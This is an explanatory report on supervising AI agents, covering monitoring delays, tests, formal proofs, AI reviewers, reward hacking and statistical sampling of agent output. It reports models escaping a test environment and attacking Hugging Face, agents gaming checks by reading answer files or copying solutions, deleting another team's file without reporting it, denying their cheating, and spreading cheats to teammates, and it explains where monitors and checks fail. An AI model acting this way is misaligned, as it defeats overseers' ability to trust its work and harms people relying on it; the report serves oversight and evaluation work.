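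People can also notice a warning sign early and fail to follow it up. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that an OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May. They count this among several missed chances to spot what the agents were doing. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

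Shorter delays also add up. If a monitor reads new activity every 10 minutes and a person takes another 30 minutes to open the alert and stop the run, an agent that acts every five seconds can take 480 more actions before it is stopped. A queue of alerts makes the delay far longer. One person investigating 48 alerts a day would need more than ten working days to get through the 509 in the earlier example, and bad runs scattered at random among them would wait about five days on average. Reviewing the alerts with the highest scores first helps if the monitor gives the worst runs high scores.

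After agents in a cybersecurity evaluation took sustained action against real people, AISI paused its riskiest evaluations of that kind. Before resuming, it introduced real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The access limits work even when the monitor misses something or the person responds late.

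An organisation can also let the monitor pause a run automatically until a person decides whether it should continue. The agent does no further harm while it waits. At the same false alarm rate as before, though, about 500 harmless runs in every 100,000 would also stop and wait for somebody to release them. Those delays are probably not worth it for an agent that is tidying a private copy of some code, but if the agent can write to a company's customer database, a few hundred delayed jobs may do less damage than 40 minutes of unsupervised mistakes.

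## Checking results with tests and AI reviewers

Automated checks examine what an agent has produced, while monitors follow what it does. The checks handle speed and scale well, because a computer can run thousands of tests on every change and alert a person only when one fails. They help much less with opacity, because most examine only the result. An agent that used a bad method can still pass, as the one in the fruit fly laboratory did.

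### What each check can establish

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Errors it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and type checks | Code or data, and rules about its form | Valid or invalid, with the place that breaks a rule | Wrong values in the right form |
| Tests | Code to run, chosen inputs and the results expected | Pass or fail for each case | Errors in cases nobody included, and mistakes in the expected results |
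| Static analysis | Code, which the tool inspects without running it, and a list of known kinds of fault | Warnings, each tied to a line | Faults that aren't on the list |
| AI reviewer | The change, and usually the request and the surrounding code | Comments in ordinary language, sometimes with a decision | No fixed class of errors, but it may miss any of them |
| Formal proof | A precise statement and a proof of it | Accepted or rejected | A statement that isn't the one people meant |

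Suppose the agent fixing the shop's invoice dates adds 13 hours to every order time. A type check confirms that the function takes a time and returns a date. It would reject a function that returned a customer's name. It accepts both 5 March and 6 March, but the test with the London order catches the mistake.

A shop with customers in 40 time zones could receive an order in any of the 525,600 minutes of a year, which makes about 21 million combinations. A computer could run them all fairly quickly, but knowing the right answer to each one is easy only when a trusted program already supplies it. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a task from another benchmark in which an agent must write a much faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The checker compares the new version's answers with the original's. The invoice function could be compared in the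 same way with a standard time zone library, which the agent should probably have used when writing the function.

Static analysis can cover parts of the code that no test runs. It might warn that a customer's time zone could be missing when the function needs it, even if every customer in the tests has one. The warning is a false alarm if another part of the program has already handled the missing value. Static analysis also has no information about which date an invoice should carry.

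An AI reviewer can compare the change with the brief. It might point out that the agent was told to stop and ask about missing time zones but used the shop's own time zone instead. The first three checks would catch this only if somebody had written the instruction as a rule or a test. But the reviewer's comment is a judgement, and somebody has to decide whether it is right.

### Proofs that a computer can check

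Tests cover the cases somebody chose, while a formal proof covers every case its statement describes. The author writes the statement and the proof in a precise language such as Lean, and a small program called a kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by the permitted rules. This check is mechanical, so it works the same way whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof.

In December 2026 Anthropic released a proof, found by an internal Claude model, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, in which vectors have lengths and angles and there may be infinitely many dimensions. A bounded linear operator maps vectors to vectors, preserves sums and scalar multiples, and stretches no vector by more than a fixed factor. For decades, mathematicians had asked whether every such operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert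 space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero vector alone and the whole space. The model showed that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has no such subspace.

*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how outsiders rebuilt the formal proof and ran it through three proof-checking kernels, written in C++, Rust and Lean itself. A false proof could pass all three only if it exploited a fault in each. The auditors also confirmed that the proof contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step, and relied only on three standard axioms. Without the axiom check, an author could prove anything by adding the conclusion as an axiom.

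So nobody has to trust the model or follow the whole argument to accept the result. This matters more as proofs get longer. Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, reports that Claude took 11 days to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to read all 13 million lines.

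People still have to read the formal statement. If it had left out the words "infinite-dimensional", a proof of a few lines would have passed every kernel without settling the problem. A one-dimensional space contains only the two trivial subspaces, so every operator on it is a "counterexample". A proof about Banach spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles, would have been correct but not new, because mathematicians already had counterexamples there. Go Check Yourself expanded the definitions in the formal statement to make sure it was about Hilbert spaces. Reading a statement this closely is slow, but the statement is far shorter than the proof.

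### Why most work has no such statement

Mathematicians had agreed on the exact question decades before anyone could answer it, but few people who give work to an agent start with an exact, agreed question.

Part of the invoice job could be stated as a formal rule that the date printed for every order is the date in the customer's time zone when the order arrived. A programmer could then prove that the function always follows this rule. But the proof would assume that the table of time zones is correct, and the table can become outdated when governments change their clocks. The proof also wouldn't show that the code is easy to maintain, or that the customer's date is the one the tax office wants on an invoice.

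Cognition lists some requirements that software developers usually leave unstated, such as reusing code the project already has, following its conventions, and writing tests that would catch a bug. Writing these down for each task might take as long as doing the work. Requirements outside software are often even harder to specify. Nobody can define precisely what it means for a summary of a client meeting to include everything important, so nobody could prove that an agent's summary does.

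### Changes that pass the tests but not the maintainers

In an experiment published in March 2026, four active maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed AI-written fixes for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real problems in open-source software. The main analysis covered 265 fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each one. They would have refused to merge roughly half of the AI-written fixes, even after the results were adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency.

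For the adjustment, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. An agent with 34% of its fixes accepted would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%. The 68% rate suggests that either standards had changed or acceptance depends a good deal on who reviews a change.

Some refusals were about untidy code or ignored conventions. But in others the fix broke something else or didn't solve the problem, so the tests had missed real bugs as well as poor style. Suppose 60 of an agent's 100 changes pass the tests and 30 of those are unacceptable. If the 40 that fail are unacceptable too, the tests have let through 30 of 70 bad changes, a miss rate of 43%. The tests seemed to reject good fixes less often than they passed bad ones. In a small check covering 27 problems, they had rejected a valid fix for only one.

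The agents in the experiment had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor could have responded to the maintainers' comments. The models are also old, and the latest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models write better code, but the gap has not disappeared.

Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 measures it on harder tasks. More than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task turning work from their own projects into tests and other grading criteria. A solution scores zero if it fails any criterion that would block a merge, and otherwise earns a weighted total. At launch in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Because the score is a weighted total, this doesn't mean maintainers would merge 45.5% of the leading model's changes.

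Some of the new criteria test thoroughness. For example, a request may mention a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a similar part nearby, and a good solution fixes both. An agent that corrected the shop's invoices but left the same error in the shop's refund notes could pass every test of the invoices and still fail a thoroughness criterion.

Most models did much worse than on the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1. Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%, while Opus 5.5 fell less, from 54.6%. Models that perform similarly on easier work may therefore differ a lot when they have to infer what the user wants. The new version's reference solutions also change 89% more lines of code on average, so the drop can't be attributed to the stricter criteria alone.

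### Passing a check without doing the task

Both orders in the invoice brief should produce the date 5 March, so a function that printed "5 March" on every invoice would pass both tests. The extra order from July rules that out, but an agent could still write code that recognises the three test orders and gets every other invoice wrong. Researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating. Neither term implies that the agent meant to deceive anyone.

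How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rates for other models: 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

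Gray Swan's definition covers fooling a test, tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent had to free space in a store of build files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A check that measured only free space would have passed this agent.

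Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. If that comes to 125 runs per model, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% corresponds to a single run. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best few models means little, though chance could not explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers.

Cheating can make an agent look much more capable than it is. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges, which a model passes by finding a hidden piece of text called a flag. On average the models passed 41.5% of the challenges but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some found published solutions on the internet, and others read the flag from files belonging to the test system. The flag was correct either way, so the automatic check could not detect the cheating,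 and the researchers had to audit the traces to find it.

Telling the models not to cheat greatly reduced cheating but did not stop it. The rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned of automatic failure. Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and four cheated more under the stricter prompts. Cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test system, so agents may respond to a ban on one shortcut by trying another.

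Asking the agent afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable check either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models AISI caught cheating did not admit it.

Agents that work in teams can learn to cheat from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. When the agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty shared record, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

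Rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. Most agents copied a cheat that was labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected. Many teams keep failed attempts where other agents can read them, to avoid repeating mistakes. Vaid's results suggest removing the attempts that failed because of cheating.

### What AI reviewers contribute

AI reviewers are now common in some open-source projects. Zhong and colleagues collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects and found that AI agents had started 55.7% of them. This share can't be generalized to all open-source projects, because they included only projects where AI had reviewed at least 100 pull requests.

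Developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 specific code changes that the AI reviewers suggested, and 56.5% of the 25,673 that people suggested. That is about 14,600 adopted suggestions from AI and 14,500 from people. But for every AI suggestion they adopted, developers left five unused. At one minute each, the unused suggestions would have taken them about 1,220 hours to review.

An unused suggestion is not necessarily a false alarm. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unused suggestions that had received a reply. Of these, 28.7% were incorrect or would have broken the code, and 16.4% were unnecessary. In another 24.0% of cases, the developer fixed the code in a different way, so the AI reviewer had probably found a real problem. Most conversations that AI started ended after its first comment, and suggestions in those conversations may have gone unused for a different mix of reasons. For example,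 developers might ignore obviously bad suggestions without replying.

Adopted suggestions don't always improve the code, either. On average, those from AI slightly increased its complexity, whereas those from people slightly reduced it. The data end in November 2025, so they cover older AI reviewers than those in use now.

The study can't provide a miss rate, because nobody knows how many faults the reviewed code contained. To measure one, a team could collect old changes whose bugs were found later, mix in some that turned out to be sound, and run the AI reviewer on all of them. The team could also use the sound changes to measure how often the reviewer raises false alarms. The changes should be private or recent, since a model's training data may include the fix to a public bug.

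AI reviewers can find faults that people have missed. While preparing FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition had an agent audit the tasks, and the agent found a security vulnerability in code that an open-source project had already accepted. People confirmed the finding before reporting it to the maintainers. But AI judges also disagree with one another, as the two judges did when classifying wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*.

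### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

When an AI agent reviews code written by an AI agent, both are often the same product. Zhong and colleagues found 928 such conversations, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own code.

Suppose an agent wrongly assumes that Auckland is 13 hours ahead of UTC all year, when in July it is only 12 hours ahead. An order that arrives at 11:30 a.m. UTC on 5 July should be dated 5 July, because it is 11:30 p.m. in Auckland, but the agent's code prints 6 July. If the agent also writes the test, the test will check for 6 July and pass. A second copy of the same model, asked to review the code and the test, may make the same assumption and approve both.

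A fresh copy is still worth having. It doesn't have the first agent's long conversation in its context, so it may notice a slip such as a forgotten file or a lost instruction. It can't be relied on to catch errors that come from the model itself, such as a false belief or a habit of misreading a certain phrase, and running more copies doesn't change this. Ten reviewers that each missed 17% of faults would together miss only 2 in 100 million if their misses were unrelated, but the misses of ten copies of one model probably are related.

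Using a different model as the reviewer should help, but different models share weaknesses because they learn from much of the same text and developers train them in similar ways. *Humanity's First Exam* offers some indirect evidence, since the errors of the models it tested were concentrated in visual perception. A second model may therefore be a poor check on an agent that has misread a scanned receipt, while a person would notice the error at once. This evidence doesn't show how often two particular models give the same wrong answer.

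Cheating is another shared weakness. All but one of the 22 models that Kouremetis tested cheated under the ordinary instructions. This is a reason not to assume that a reviewer model from a different developer will flag cheating, although it doesn't establish that one model would approve another's.

### The arithmetic of combined checks

Suppose agents submit 200 faulty changes. An AI reviewer misses 34 of them (17%), and a set of tests misses 100 (50%). A change escapes only if both checks miss it. If their misses are independent, the tests will miss half of the 34 changes that got past the reviewer. That leaves 17, so the combined miss rate is 8.5%. If the tests miss all 34, the combined rate is still 17%, and the tests have added nothing. In general:

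combined miss rate = first check's miss rate × second check's miss rate on whatever the first one missed

People tend to put the second check's overall miss rate into this formula, which is right only if the two checks miss faults independently. If the tests miss 50% of all faults but 80% of the faults the AI reviewer misses, the combined miss rate is 13.6%. The overlap can also be smaller than chance would produce. A team that knows where its reviewer fails could write tests for those cases, and if these tests missed only 10% of the 34 faults the reviewer missed, the combined rate would be 1.7%.

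In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the human testers and the AI classifier missed the same commands slightly more often than chance would predict. If their misses had been independent, 9.5% of the commands would have got past both, but 10.4% did.

Combining checks increases false alarms if the team holds a change whenever either check flags it. If the AI reviewer wrongly flags 10% of sound changes and the tests wrongly fail 5%, the team will hold between 10% and 15% of its sound changes. Overlap is an advantage here because the team delays fewer sound changes when both checks flag the same ones.

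The best way to reduce shared misses is to use checks that work differently from each other. For the July invoice, a time zone database is a better second check than another language model, because its answer doesn't come from the same training. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a grading system that combines tests, written criteria and other verifiers, and that people had deliberately tried to fool. The company reports an 81% lower false positive rate than a rival benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. A false positive here is presumably a bad solution that passes, which would make it a miss. It's hard to know how good the reduction is without the underlying rates, because it could mean a fall from 50% to 9.5% or from 5% to about 1%.

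### Keeping the agent away from the answers

Tests are a stronger check when someone other than the agent writes them, preferably from the brief and before the code exists. A person who looked up the time difference for July would write a test that expects 5 July, which would expose the agent's mistake. If people don't have time to write every test, they can write those for the riskiest cases and let the agent write the rest. A different model can also write tests if it works from the brief and hasn't seen the code, because seeing the code could lead it to adopt the first agent's assumptions.

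An agent that can't see all the tests will find it harder to write code that only satisfies the tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the earlier version of the benchmark as grading each change with withheld tests and criteria written by maintainers. A supervisor could do the same on the invoice job by giving the agent the Auckland and London orders and withholding a dozen others.

Withheld tests lose their value if the agent can keep trying. Each time it learns that it has failed one, it gets a clue about what the test requires, and after enough attempts it may pass without solving the general problem. It's safer to let the agent run one set of tests as often as it likes and keep another for the final decision. If the agent's change fails the final tests, the supervisor can describe the fault in general terms and write new test cases.

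The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the tests or read the files that contain the answers. Some of the models Kouremetis tested found the flag in such files. These access limits would not have protected the shared build files in Gray Swan's example, because deleting files was part of the job. There the check has to cover more, for instance by confirming that every file still in use is in place after the clean-up.

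A supervisor can test whether an agent cheats on a particular kind of work by planting a shortcut and checking whether the agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in a set of programming tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, because people and AI judges can both be unreliable at recognising cheating. A shop could similarly leave a file of expected invoice dates where the agent has no reason to look, and record whether the agent opens it. If it does, the work it has passed on needs closer checking. An agent that ignores the file may still use a shortcut nobody thought to plant.

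## Checking only a sample

Automated checks miss some errors, and people can't read everything agents produce to find out how many. They can examine a sample closely and accept the rest unread. Sampling helps with scale because the team decides how much to read. It also helps with opacity, since a reviewer with ten results to check instead of a thousand has time to read the traces and may notice an unsound method, such as the shortcut in the fruit fly laboratory. It does not help with speed, because the agent has usually finished before anyone selects its work.

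A small sample can support a conclusion about a very large amount of work. The inspector general's office of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined how Utah decided who could stay on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The state had handled 193,009 people's cases in six months. The auditors checked 140 and found mistakes in 6, or 4.3%. At that rate, about 8,300 of the state's cases would contain mistakes. If this was a simple random sample, the true rate is probably between 2% and 9%.

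The width of that range depends on the 140 and hardly at all on the 193,009. A rule such as "check 5% of the work" is therefore a poor way to choose a sample size. Under that rule, a team with 200 results would check only 10, which is too few to learn much, and a team with 200,000 would check 10,000, probably more than it needs.

What a reviewer can conclude from a sample also depends on how they choose the items. Auditors ideally select at random from the whole population so that they can assume the sample represents it, according to *A note on efficient audit sample selection* (2021). People who choose by hand may unintentionally favour short, recent or familiar items. Agents sometimes behave differently when monitored, and selecting at random after the run also helps with this because neither the agent nor its supervisor can know in advance which work someone will check.

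### What a clean sample proves

Let *p* be the share of results that contain an error and *s* the chance that the reviewer notices an error when checking a result that has one. Each check then reveals an error with probability *ps*. The chance of finding at least one error in *n* checks is:

1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ

If 2% of an agent's results are wrong and the reviewer notices 80% of errors, checking 100 results gives the reviewer an 80% chance of finding at least one error. A reviewer who noticed every error would have an 87% chance.

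Supervisors more often face the reverse problem. They have found no errors and want to know how common errors could still be. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 result in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who catches every error needs to check about 3,000 results and find none wrong. If 1 in 1,000 were wrong, a sample of that size would contain no errors only about one time in 20. A reviewer who notices half of all errors would need to check about 6,000 results without finding one. A reviewer who notices only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that the testers refused, would need to check about 22,000.

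At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean checks, then divided by *s*, the share of errors the reviewer notices. After 300 clean checks, the limit is about 1% for a reviewer who notices every error and 2% for one who notices half. Showing that errors are rarer than 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean checks even for a perfect reviewer. At ten minutes per check, that is 500 hours, so few teams can do it by sampling alone.

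The formula works only if errors occur independently. If an agent writes one function that prints the dates on 50 invoices, a mistake in the function may put the wrong date on all 50. Checking every invoice then provides little more evidence about the agent than checking one. It's better to sample 50 separate jobs.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Factories have long used acceptance sampling to decide whether a batch of goods is good enough without inspecting every item. NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?* describes the simplest plan, which sets how many items to check and how many of them can be bad before the inspector rejects the batch.

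Suppose an agent transcribes 5,000 expense receipts a month. The supervisor checks 100 at random and accepts the batch if at most one is wrong. If a share *p* of the receipts is wrong, the chance of acceptance is the chance of finding none plus the chance of finding exactly one:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ + 100*p*(1 − *p*)⁹⁹

The table compares this plan with a stricter one and a larger one, assuming that the reviewer notices every error.

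| Plan | Accepted if 0.5% are bad | Accepted if 2% are bad | Accepted if 5% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check 100, allow no bad items | 61% | 13% | 0.6% |
| Check 100, allow 1 | 91% | 40% | 4% |
| Check 460, allow 5 | 97% | 10% | Under 0.1% |

Checking 100 items and allowing one bad one is a reasonable plan for someone who is happy with 0.5% errors and mainly wants to catch batches with 5%. But two in five batches with 2% errors would pass, so it is a poor plan for someone who can't tolerate that rate. Allowing no bad items catches more of these batches, but it also rejects 39% of the batches with only 0.5% errors.

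In manufacturing, the supplier loses when an inspector rejects a good batch, and the customer loses when a bad one passes. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes how a plan can protect both. A supervisor of agents bears both risks, either spending hours on a needless full check or answering for the errors that got through. One way to choose a plan, according to NIST, is to set how often batches should be accepted at two different error rates, then solve for the sample size and the number of bad items allowed. A supervisor who wants to accept at least 95% of batches with 0.5% errors, but no more than about 10% of batches with 2% errors, needs the plan with 460 checks, which is more than four times the work of checking 100.

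If 0.5% of the 5,000 receipts in an accepted batch are wrong, about 25 wrong receipts go into the accounts. Batches are also accepted more often when the reviewer misses errors. If the reviewer notices only half of them, then under the plan that checks 100 receipts and allows one error, 74% of batches with 2% errors are accepted, and 28% of those with 5%.

When a batch fails, the supervisor can check the rest of it, or find the cause and have the agent redo the batch. Drawing another sample from the same batch in the hope of a better result makes the check unreliable, because a batch with 2% errors has a 79% chance of passing at least one of three attempts.

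### Which items to check

A simple random sample gives every item the same chance of selection. In stratified sampling, the reviewer first sorts the work into categories, such as payment changes and documentation changes, then picks a set share from each at random. In risk-based selection, the reviewer checks the items most likely to be wrong or to do harm.

Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes. Of the 100 that affect payments, 10 are bad, and of the 900 routine ones, 9 are bad. The overall error rate is 1.9%. The table gives the average result for a reviewer who has time to check 100 changes and catches every bad one among them.

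| Selection | Bad changes found | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 1.9 | 1.9% |
| 10 payment changes and 90 routine ones | 1.9 | 1.9% |
| 50 payment changes and 50 routine ones | 5.5 | 1.9% after weighting |
| All 100 payment changes | 10 | 10% |

Checking only the payment changes is worthwhile because it finds five times as many errors as a random sample. But treating the 10% as the agents' overall error rate would overestimate that rate fivefold, and assuming that the routine changes were fine would miss nearly half of the bad ones.

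Checking 50 of each kind is a compromise. The reviewer has to weight each kind's rate of bad changes by its share of all the work, which gives 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1%, or 1.9%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 5.5%. The weighted estimate is also rough, because finding one bad change among the 50 routine ones adds 1.8 percentage points.

The US tax agency, the IRS, uses both approaches. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) explains that the agency's operational audits are meant to collect money, so they target tax returns that are likely to be wrong. Its research audits use a stratified random sample to estimate how much tax people fail to pay, and also supply data for the model that predicts which returns are risky. Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers, but this objection is weaker for agents because a needless check takes only the reviewer's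 time. A team could spend most of its review hours on risky changes and also check a small random sample of the rest, partly to find out whether the changes it classed as low-risk really are.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested models' own confidence as a guide to the risk of error in their answers to multiple-choice questions. More confident answers were generally more accurate, but many models were badly overconfident. A reviewer who checked mostly low-confidence answers would see too few of the confident mistakes.

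Confidence was still useful for sorting answers into categories. A simple random sample of 200 answers would typically give an estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy that was off by about 2.8 percentage points. When the 200 checks were divided among the categories in proportion to their size, the estimate was typically off by 2.46 points. Dividing the checks equally was worse than not sorting, with a typical error of 4.56 points, because most answers fell into a few large categories.

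### Deciding where to look along the way

Supervisors who suspect a weakness often check a few cases and use the results to decide where to look next, instead of fixing a sample in advance. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) that such targeted audits, often of only 10 to 50 cases, can reveal a failure quickly but can't support claims about average performance. Passing such an audit also doesn't prove that a system is reliable, because the auditor may have looked in the wrong places.

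Someone who recalculates an ordinary statistical test after every check, and stops once the result looks convincing, will eventually find a "significant" failure even if none exists. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each check as a bet that the system has a weakness.

In a simple version of their method, a supervisor who suspects that an agent gets more than 10% of time zone jobs wrong starts with a score of 1. Each bad result triples the score, and each good one multiplies it by 7/9. If the true error rate is 10% or less, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Four bad results and five good ones give 3⁴ × (7/9)⁵, or about 23, so the supervisor can conclude that the suspicion was right. In some of the researchers' tests, about 20 cases were enough to reach a conclusion.

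### Planting errors to test the reviewer

All these calculations depend on what share of the errors the reviewer notices. A team can estimate this by planting known errors in the work before the review. Suppose the reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70%, along with 21 real ones. If those 21 are also 70% of the real errors, the work contained about 21 ÷ 0.7 = 30 real errors, and about 9 remain. The team must also remove the six planted errors that the reviewer missed.

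The estimate assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find. If the real ones are subtler and the reviewer finds only half of them, there are 42 in total and the reviewer has missed 21. Using agents' past mistakes makes planted errors more realistic, but the team can only plant mistakes that someone eventually noticed, so even these may be too easy to find. Twenty planted errors are also too few for a precise estimate. A reviewer who finds 14 of 20 could plausibly have a long-run detection rate from 48% to 86%, which would put the number of real errors between about 25 and 44.

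Airports have used planted errors to test the security screeners who look for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. Software occasionally adds a picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real bag. When the screener reports a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether it was fake. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport from 2015 to 2019. The software added fake threats to the images of 2.9% of bags.

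To check whether the scores reflected how well screeners found real threats, the researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the same screeners. Screeners found 79% of these items. Those who did better with fake threats also did better with real ones, and the odds of passing a covert test were nearly 1.5 times as high for each standard deviation of improvement in the fake-threat score. But screeners found a larger share of the fake threats than of the real items, so a screener who finds 90% of the fakes will probably find less than 90% of the real items. Some fakes were easy to recognise because they looked artificial.

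Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took about 100 fake threats per screener. At that level, 70% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. Later in the study, when most screeners scored highly and differed less, reaching 0.7 took up to 189. The usual advice is to require at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 fake threats in six months. Twenty planted errors may therefore give a team a rough idea of how its reviews perform, but they are too few to rank its reviewers fairly.

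Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. The screeners knew about the fake threats, which may reduce the distrust that Bainbridge expected staged failures to cause. However, a screener who learns that a suspicious object was fake may assume that the rest of the bag is safe. Someone reviewing an agent's code could similarly stop looking after finding the planted error.

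### Samples of AI systems' work

Researchers who use agents in their studies already check samples of the output. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes agents that screen papers on human-AI collaboration, review them and extract their results for a meta-analysis, which combines the findings of many studies. The researchers checked 30 papers at each of the three steps, and a separate AI agent audited its own random samples of 30. The audit agent found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size in the extracted results. Even if the agent notices every error, finding none in 30 papers is consistent with errors in almost 10% of all the papers. The researchers regard their human checks as a sanity check, not a formal study of reliability.

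Reviewers can sometimes check everything in part of the work. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), two people independently checked every item in the smaller automated steps. In the two largest steps, they checked up to 40 random items from each of 40 software systems, and a third person settled disagreements. That gives up to 1,600 items for judging a step as a whole, but much weaker evidence about any one system. Even if all 40 items checked from a system were correct, its error rate could still be about 7%.

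A team should also sample the work that its automated checks reject, since it may otherwise never notice when they reject good work. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) evaluates AI translations of mathematical statements into the formal language Lean. People checked a sample of the translations that an AI judge had accepted and found almost all of them faithful to the original. They also checked 74 that had compiled but failed the automated criterion, and judged 16 of them (21.6%) faithful.

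Another way to save human effort is to have an AI judge check everything and use people only to measure the judge's errors. Suppose people find that the judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If it accepts 84% of all answers, the share of all answers that are correct is (84 − 40) ÷ (95 − 40), or 80%.

The correction works, but it rarely saved effort in the experiments by Choi and colleagues. Each of eight models judged the answers of the other seven. Measuring the judge took fewer human checks than estimating accuracy directly from a random sample in only 6 of the 56 pairs. On questions with images, it didn't reduce the number of human checks for any pair. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it as the judge would have taken about four times as many human checks as direct estimation. Like any check, a judge can be right most of the time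 and still be poor at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Newer models may be better judges, and open-ended work could give different results.

Utah is testing sampling in medicine, where errors can be more serious. An AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for drugs patients already take. According to Healthesystems, doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals before they reach a pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterwards. They then review 5% to 10% each month. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) adds that this last phase uses random sampling and can begin only if the first two show that the system is safe.

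Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. In the first five months, Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. The company also reports a figure of 97%, but this counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it, so a second opinion could only raise the score. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the system received 2,317 requests from January to September, and that both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals with safety concerns.

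That volume is about 257 requests a month, so a sample of 5% to 10% would contain 13 to 26 cases. If 1% of the AI's decisions were unsafe, a month's sample would have a 12% to 23% chance of including at least one. The state could learn more by basing the sample size on the error rate it needs to detect. At this volume, that might mean continuing to review every case.

### Errors that a sample lets through

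Checking a sample can't stop a harmful action, and it may take a long time to reveal that something is wrong. If a team checks a random 5% of results, the first bad result in its sample will on average be the 20th bad result the agents have produced. That average is the same whether errors are common or rare, though rare errors take longer to accumulate. If the reviewer notices only half of the errors in the sample, the first one noticed will on average be the 40th. Sampling is therefore probably adequate for errors a shop can correct later, such as wrong invoice dates, but not for errors as serious as deleting a customer database.

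Random samples are also poor at finding rare disasters. Suppose 1 run in 100,000 destroys important data. A company whose agents complete 100,000 runs a month should expect about one such loss each month, but a random sample of 1,000 of those runs has only a 1% chance of including it. A perfect reviewer would have to check about 300,000 runs and find no such loss to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, and the company would almost certainly learn of the problem from an actual loss before then.

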